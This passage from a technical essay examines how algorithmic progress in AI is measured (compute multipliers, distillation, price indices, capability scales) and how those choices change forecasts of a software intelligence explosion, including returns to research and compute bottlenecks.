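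Reasoning models show the same unevenness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiplier with a large thinking budget was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no gain from reasoning, including GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Developers can train models more easily on mathematics problems than on creative writing because computers can easily check the answers.

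The choice of test can determine whether progress appears to have accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed none. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

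*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and argues that some changes, such as training on human feedback and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, can't really be quantified as efficiency. This seems too strong for tasks that an ordinary model can already partly do. If a small model with the extra training matches a larger one without it, the ratio of their compute is a valid multiplier for that task. The argument is right about tasks that an ordinary model can't do at any size. Davidson and colleagues gave no multiplier for many programs that let a model browse the web or run code, because a language model can't do either on its own.

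### Distillation and the missing teacher

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can appear to save a great deal of training compute. Epoch AI's newsletter post cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. That is a multiplier of roughly 33, ignoring the small loss in performance.

The calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT, the teacher. A developer who had to train BERT first would need 103% of BERT's training compute to get one DistilBERT, and would save nothing. Ten such students would take 130% in total, while training ten models the size of BERT would take 1,000%, about 7.7 times as much. The multiplier therefore depends on how many students are trained from the same teacher.

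The missing compute can be very large. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained on answers generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain at about 10×. They also estimate that training GPT-4 alone took about 240 times as much compute as training Orca.

Counting the teacher's compute would correct the compute total, but distillation would still require a teacher that already exists. Suppose the best model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and distillation has a multiplier of 30. A developer with another 10²⁵ FLOP would have a calculated effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but could not use distillation to train a model as good as that figure implies, because there would be no better model to learn from.

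Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of software progress because compute used outside the final training run could distort the results. It isn't always clear which models to exclude. Epoch AI's newsletter post suggests that even o3, a leading OpenAI model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on an ordinary model, V3. Ho and Berg could not cleanly measure the gain from reasoning by comparing the two, because V3 had itself learned partly from an earlier version of R1.

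### Measuring progress in money

Prices offer another common unit, since a company can compare a dollar spent on training with a dollar spent on running a model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by their price. They then fitted

log P = β₀ + β₁s + β₂t

where P is the price of running the benchmark, s is the model's score on a transformed scale and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price changes at a given score.

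Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on Mock AIME. These rates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but the data were too sparse to rule out zero progress.

To isolate the contribution of software, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3× a year. But a single rate is no more reliable in dollars than in FLOP. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group.

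The price of reaching a given score fell, but running the model with the best score became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. On a log-odds scale, GPQA Diamond scores among the best-value models rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when the regression held the price of running the test constant. About half of that progress therefore came with higher spending per test. The seven record-setting models showed no such difference, but seven models are too few to be conclusive.

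Robinson's objection to measuring capital by its value also applies to price-based measures of progress. If a company halves its price because a rival has entered the market, a price-based measure shows progress even though the software hasn't changed. Restricting the data to downloadable models reduces this problem but leaves out many of the best models.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how list prices depend on a model's capability and on the month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year. Prices for the same models, tracked from month to month, fell by only 7% a year, because the improvement came mostly from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpassed.

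A fall of 40% a year is far slower than a fivefold or tenfold fall. Zhu's index covers the whole market, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the lowest price above a fixed level of capability fell by just 37% to 57% a year in the same data. The two studies also cover different periods, and Zhu uses tokens as the unit, while Gundlach and colleagues price whole benchmarks.

For a buyer, the price of a completed task matters more than the price of a token. Zhu calculated three series of task prices. In logarithms, the series starting in April 2025 rises by 0.31 a year, the one starting in September 2025 rises by 0.79, and the one starting in March 2026 falls by 0.48. Whether tasks became cheaper along with tokens therefore depends on the time window and perhaps on the method, which differs between the series. All three intervals include zero, and Zhu withdrew an earlier version's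 conclusion about task prices. The main weakness is that the number of tokens each model needs comes from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months.

List prices can also differ from what customers pay. Fortune (2026) reports that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March 2026, according to figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. The share of usage going to the most advanced models also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some of the price drop therefore probably comes from customers moving to cheaper models, which isn't software progress.

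Another option is to compare the cost of an AI system with that of a person doing the same task. Redwood Research reports that AI costs are well below human costs even at task lengths where models succeed 80% of the time. For such tasks, paying several times the running cost could still be worthwhile if it makes the answer more reliable.

### One capability scale

The best defence of a common unit is to keep FLOP but replace the single benchmark with a general index, such as Epoch's Capabilities Index, which uses the method of the Rosetta Stone paper. Any innovation that raises a model's score is then treated as multiplying its training compute by e^(ΔC/k), where ΔC is the rise in the score and k is the rise that comes from multiplying training compute by e. A calculator that helps only with arithmetic would barely move the index, so it would no longer look as valuable as a large increase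 in training.

Published scores give a rough estimate of the gain from reasoning. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, at its high setting, scores 2.28. If both used about the same training compute and k is 0.168, the gain is e^(0.51/0.168), or about 21×. The lowest value of k from the LLaMA families would give 70×, and the highest 13×. The same calculation for the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget gives about 4.4×.

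These figures depend on the assumption that the mix of benchmarks represents what people want from AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models do especially well. A different mix could change the multiplier even if the models stayed the same.

They also assume that the distances between scores are meaningful, which is harder to check than whether the ranking is right. Zhu built a similar capability scale and then removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into models' training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated fall in prices was only about half as fast under two of Zhu's three methods. The third showed a smaller slowdown that could be due to chance. Effective compute also relies on distances. Stretching the whole scale evenly would not change the multipliers,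 because k would stretch with it, but stretching one part more than another would.

A general index still omits the cost of running the model. A model can score higher by generating more reasoning tokens, and the formula converts the whole increase into training compute without subtracting anything for those tokens. One remedy is to compare models at the same cost per task. Gundlach and colleagues did this for individual benchmarks. The best GPQA Diamond score available on a limited budget levelled off, while scores on Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified kept rising at about the same rate whatever the budget.

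## What the choice of measure changes in forecasts of an intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do AI research and improve their own software faster and faster, without more chips. Forecasters who model one have to convert a compute multiplier into an amount of research. An error in the multiplier's growth rate can make these models forecast a slowdown instead of an acceleration, whereas in a history of AI it would change only the totals.

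### From better software to more research

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, represents software by one number, equivalent to A in E = A × C. It starts at 1 and grows with spending on software research, I:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−φ) × I^λ

Here θ sets how productive research is and λ sets how much extra progress comes from extra spending. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as software improves. The same A multiplies the compute for training models and the compute for running them, so a tenfold gain in A allows better models and also lets the same chips run ten times as many copies. Cleaner training data might improve models without increasing the number of copies the chips can run. *GATE* acknowledges in its introduction that this framework reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses differences between scales of compute.

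Forecasts of a software explosion usually depend on the returns to software research, r (not the rate of profit), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient.

In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research and their number is proportional to A. If X is cumulative research effort, then with suitable units

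A = X^r, and X grows by A per year

The growth rate of X is therefore X^(r−1). It rises as X grows if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort, both in logarithms. Suppose effort has been doubling every year. Progress of 3× a year, the estimate from the 2024 statistical fit, gives an r of log 3/log 2, or about 1.58. Progress of 1.57× a year, the joint rate from the grid of public recipes and datasets, gives about 0.65. If the first doubling of cumulative effort after automation takes 12 months, the model predicts:

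| | r = 1.58 | r = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of effort | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8 months | 15 months |
| Third | 5.3 months | 19 months |
| Fourth | 3.6 months | 25 months |
| Efficiency gain after four doublings | 81× | 6× |

With the higher r, each doubling of effort triples the number of AI researchers, who then do twice as much work in two-thirds of the time. The periods shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 36 months, by which time the model predicts infinite efficiency. Real software would reach limits first, so *GATE* includes a ceiling.

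The 3× rate describes the losses of published models of many sizes, while the 1.57× rate describes the test scores of small models trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. The example shows how sensitive r is, but neither value is an estimate of r.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. According to Epoch AI's newsletter post, they also noted that published estimates of r rely on the 3× figure, which is probably too low. Because r depends on logarithms, going from 3× to 10× would multiply it by 2.1 if effort grew at the same rate. This is less than the post's writer, who prefers 10×, suggests in saying that the correction should raise r several-fold.

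The growth of research effort matters just as much. If effort has been tripling every year instead of doubling, progress of 3× a year gives an r of 1. Progress of 10× a year gives an r of only 0.77 if effort has been growing 20-fold a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and also finds that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. It adds that a system can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible.

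### When compute stops growing

A software-only explosion holds compute fixed, but researchers measured all these rates while training budgets were growing. If multipliers depend on scale, part of the measured progress came from the bigger budgets:

growth of A = growth of A at fixed compute + s × growth of compute

All three growth rates are in logarithms, and s is the percentage by which the multiplier rises when compute rises by 1%. Only the first term on the right can continue in a software-only explosion.

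With an s of 0.5 and budgets growing fourfold a year, the multiplier for Method R from the made-up test doubles every year without any invention. A forecaster who saw research effort also doubling every year would conclude that r was 1, even though the research had produced nothing.

For real methods, Forethought's gains of 21,400× with growing budgets and 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP amount to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. If research effort doubled every year, r would be about 1.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, on opposite sides of the threshold. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer.

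Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might be half as fast with fixed training compute. This would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Measured r would then have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. That requires measured progress of more than 4× a year if effort doubles every year, or more than 9× if it triples.

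Epoch AI's post also argues that existing models overstate the returns to research for this reason. Its writer now considers an intelligence explosion less likely than before investigating, despite favoring a higher estimate of the rate of software progress, but doesn't think the compute bottleneck is strong enough to rule one out.

### Why the correction could go either way

Replacing the 7-month doubling time with the 13-month one is not enough to correct a forecast, because the 13-month figure describes progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and an explosion might begin when training runs use something like a billion times more. Forethought argues that scale dependence can therefore raise a forecast as well as lower it. If some methods become useful only with large amounts of compute, each increase in scale opens a new set of possible improvements. Researchers have had little time to explore those available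 at the largest scales, so an explosion that starts there might yield many of them.

This is a reason to trust the historical rate less, but it isn't evidence for a faster one. Growing compute also helps researchers recognise good ideas. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today, because the transformer's advantage has become so large. When compute stops growing, the advantages of undiscovered methods stop growing too, and researchers lose this help.

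Progress at fixed compute could still be fast. Automated researchers might find methods with much steeper scaling curves, or many improvements that help equally at every scale. According to Epoch AI's post, both are probably hard to find, because otherwise human researchers would have found them already. That argument is weakened by a point from Cunningham and colleagues: developers who expected larger compute budgets had little reason to search for methods that make the most of a fixed one.

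Better data might also depend less on compute, and it accounted for more of the gain than better recipes did in the recipe-and-dataset grid. Epoch AI's post raises the possibility of an explosion driven only by better reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks that a model can practise and be scored on. AI systems could perhaps build these environments themselves.

Forethought expects data to become harder to improve once AI passes human level. Much of the improvement so far has come from selecting the best human writing or paying experts to demonstrate their skills. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples than any person has produced. They would also have to learn newly invented methods without the millions of human-written explanations and programs they had for learning current ones.

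Forethought still expects progress to accelerate, because these handicaps should slow every stage by about the same proportion. In the example with an r of 1.58, if every period took 50% longer, the first three would last 18, 12 and 8 months instead of 12, 8 and 5.3. Each would still be two-thirds as long as the one before. A proportional slowdown that stays constant leaves r unchanged, but one that grows with each stage would lower it. The constant slowdown is an assumption, because nobody has much experience of making data better than the best human work.

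### Separating researchers from experiments

In the simplest model, a laboratory with twice as many AI researchers does twice as much research. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if the chips can run only a limited number of experiments, extra researchers eventually have little to do.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can replace compute. It is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits the speed of progress however many researchers there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates these limits assuming that the two inputs start with equal weight. If σ is 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing, progress could become at most five or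 six times as fast as it is now. If σ is 0.83, the limit is about 32 times.

Tom Davidson, who wrote that analysis, thinks σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Estimates from factories measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Researchers may also be able to learn what they need from smaller experiments. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

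A sceptic could answer that what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which better software doesn't increase. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer of these over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This reply relies on the disputed measure of progress. If larger training runs produced much of the measured progress, research could have become less productive without measured progress slowing.

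Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ directly from 27 observations of wages, headcounts and compute costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the firms used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that labour easily replaces compute.

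They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Frontier training runs had grown so quickly that each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

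If the estimate of σ above 1 is right, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1, as in the simplest model. If the estimate below 1 is right, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find so quickly that progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to decide the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each firm's research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

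The model separates compute from labour but still uses one number for the quality of algorithms, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. Whitfill and Wu also assume that better algorithms increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same factor, which leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. This assumption fails if a method helps large runs more than small ones. Labour is also an aggregate, since the data include employees outside research and the model treats an AI researcher as a perfect substitute for a human one.

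Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's post gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Scoring these forecasts would require specifying the reference algorithm.

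### A threshold that moves with the measure

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three factors. The first is the return to research, estimated in the same way as r. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The third is the number of index points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three exceeds 1.

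They set the first part at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5 points. The second must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower because the engineers probably overestimated the benefit.

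This result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. The paper lists several published rates, and the same arithmetic gives a different threshold for each:

| Annual software progress | Return to research if effort triples each year | Required gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
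| 3× (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 10× (Epoch AI newsletter) | 2.10 | 0.07 |

At 10× a year, the threshold falls to about 3.2×, which is below the productivity gain the engineers reported. It would be premature to conclude that an acceleration is already under way, because the true gain could still be below the threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

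In their calculation, Cunningham and colleagues also combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a new aggregate, research effort, weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. This is close to a Törnqvist index and is justified in a similar way, by assuming that firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs. But laboratories don't publish these shares. The method also assumes that all three inputs interact with existing software in the same way, which is Solow's separability condition again.

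The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. It applies to software only if capability depends on A × C, so that doubling either has the same effect. In the paper's extreme case, algorithms are already ahead of the available compute, so a 1% increase in compute raises performance by 2% but a 1% improvement in algorithms does nothing. A forecaster who applied the 2% figure to algorithms would predict a strong feedback loop where there was none.

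Splitting software into parts can also change the forecast from an explosion to a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together, with AI improving only one of them. Suppose each process uses half the compute. Making one ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55%, an overall gain of 1.8×. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain to 1.98×, and the gain can never exceed 2×. A model with a single software efficiency term, A, would project the early gains continuing indefinitely.

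AI systems may well improve some parts of the process much sooner than others, because it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a new architecture will work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment, published in July 2026, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, but they suggest that forecasters can't safely add AI and human researchers at a fixed exchange rate.
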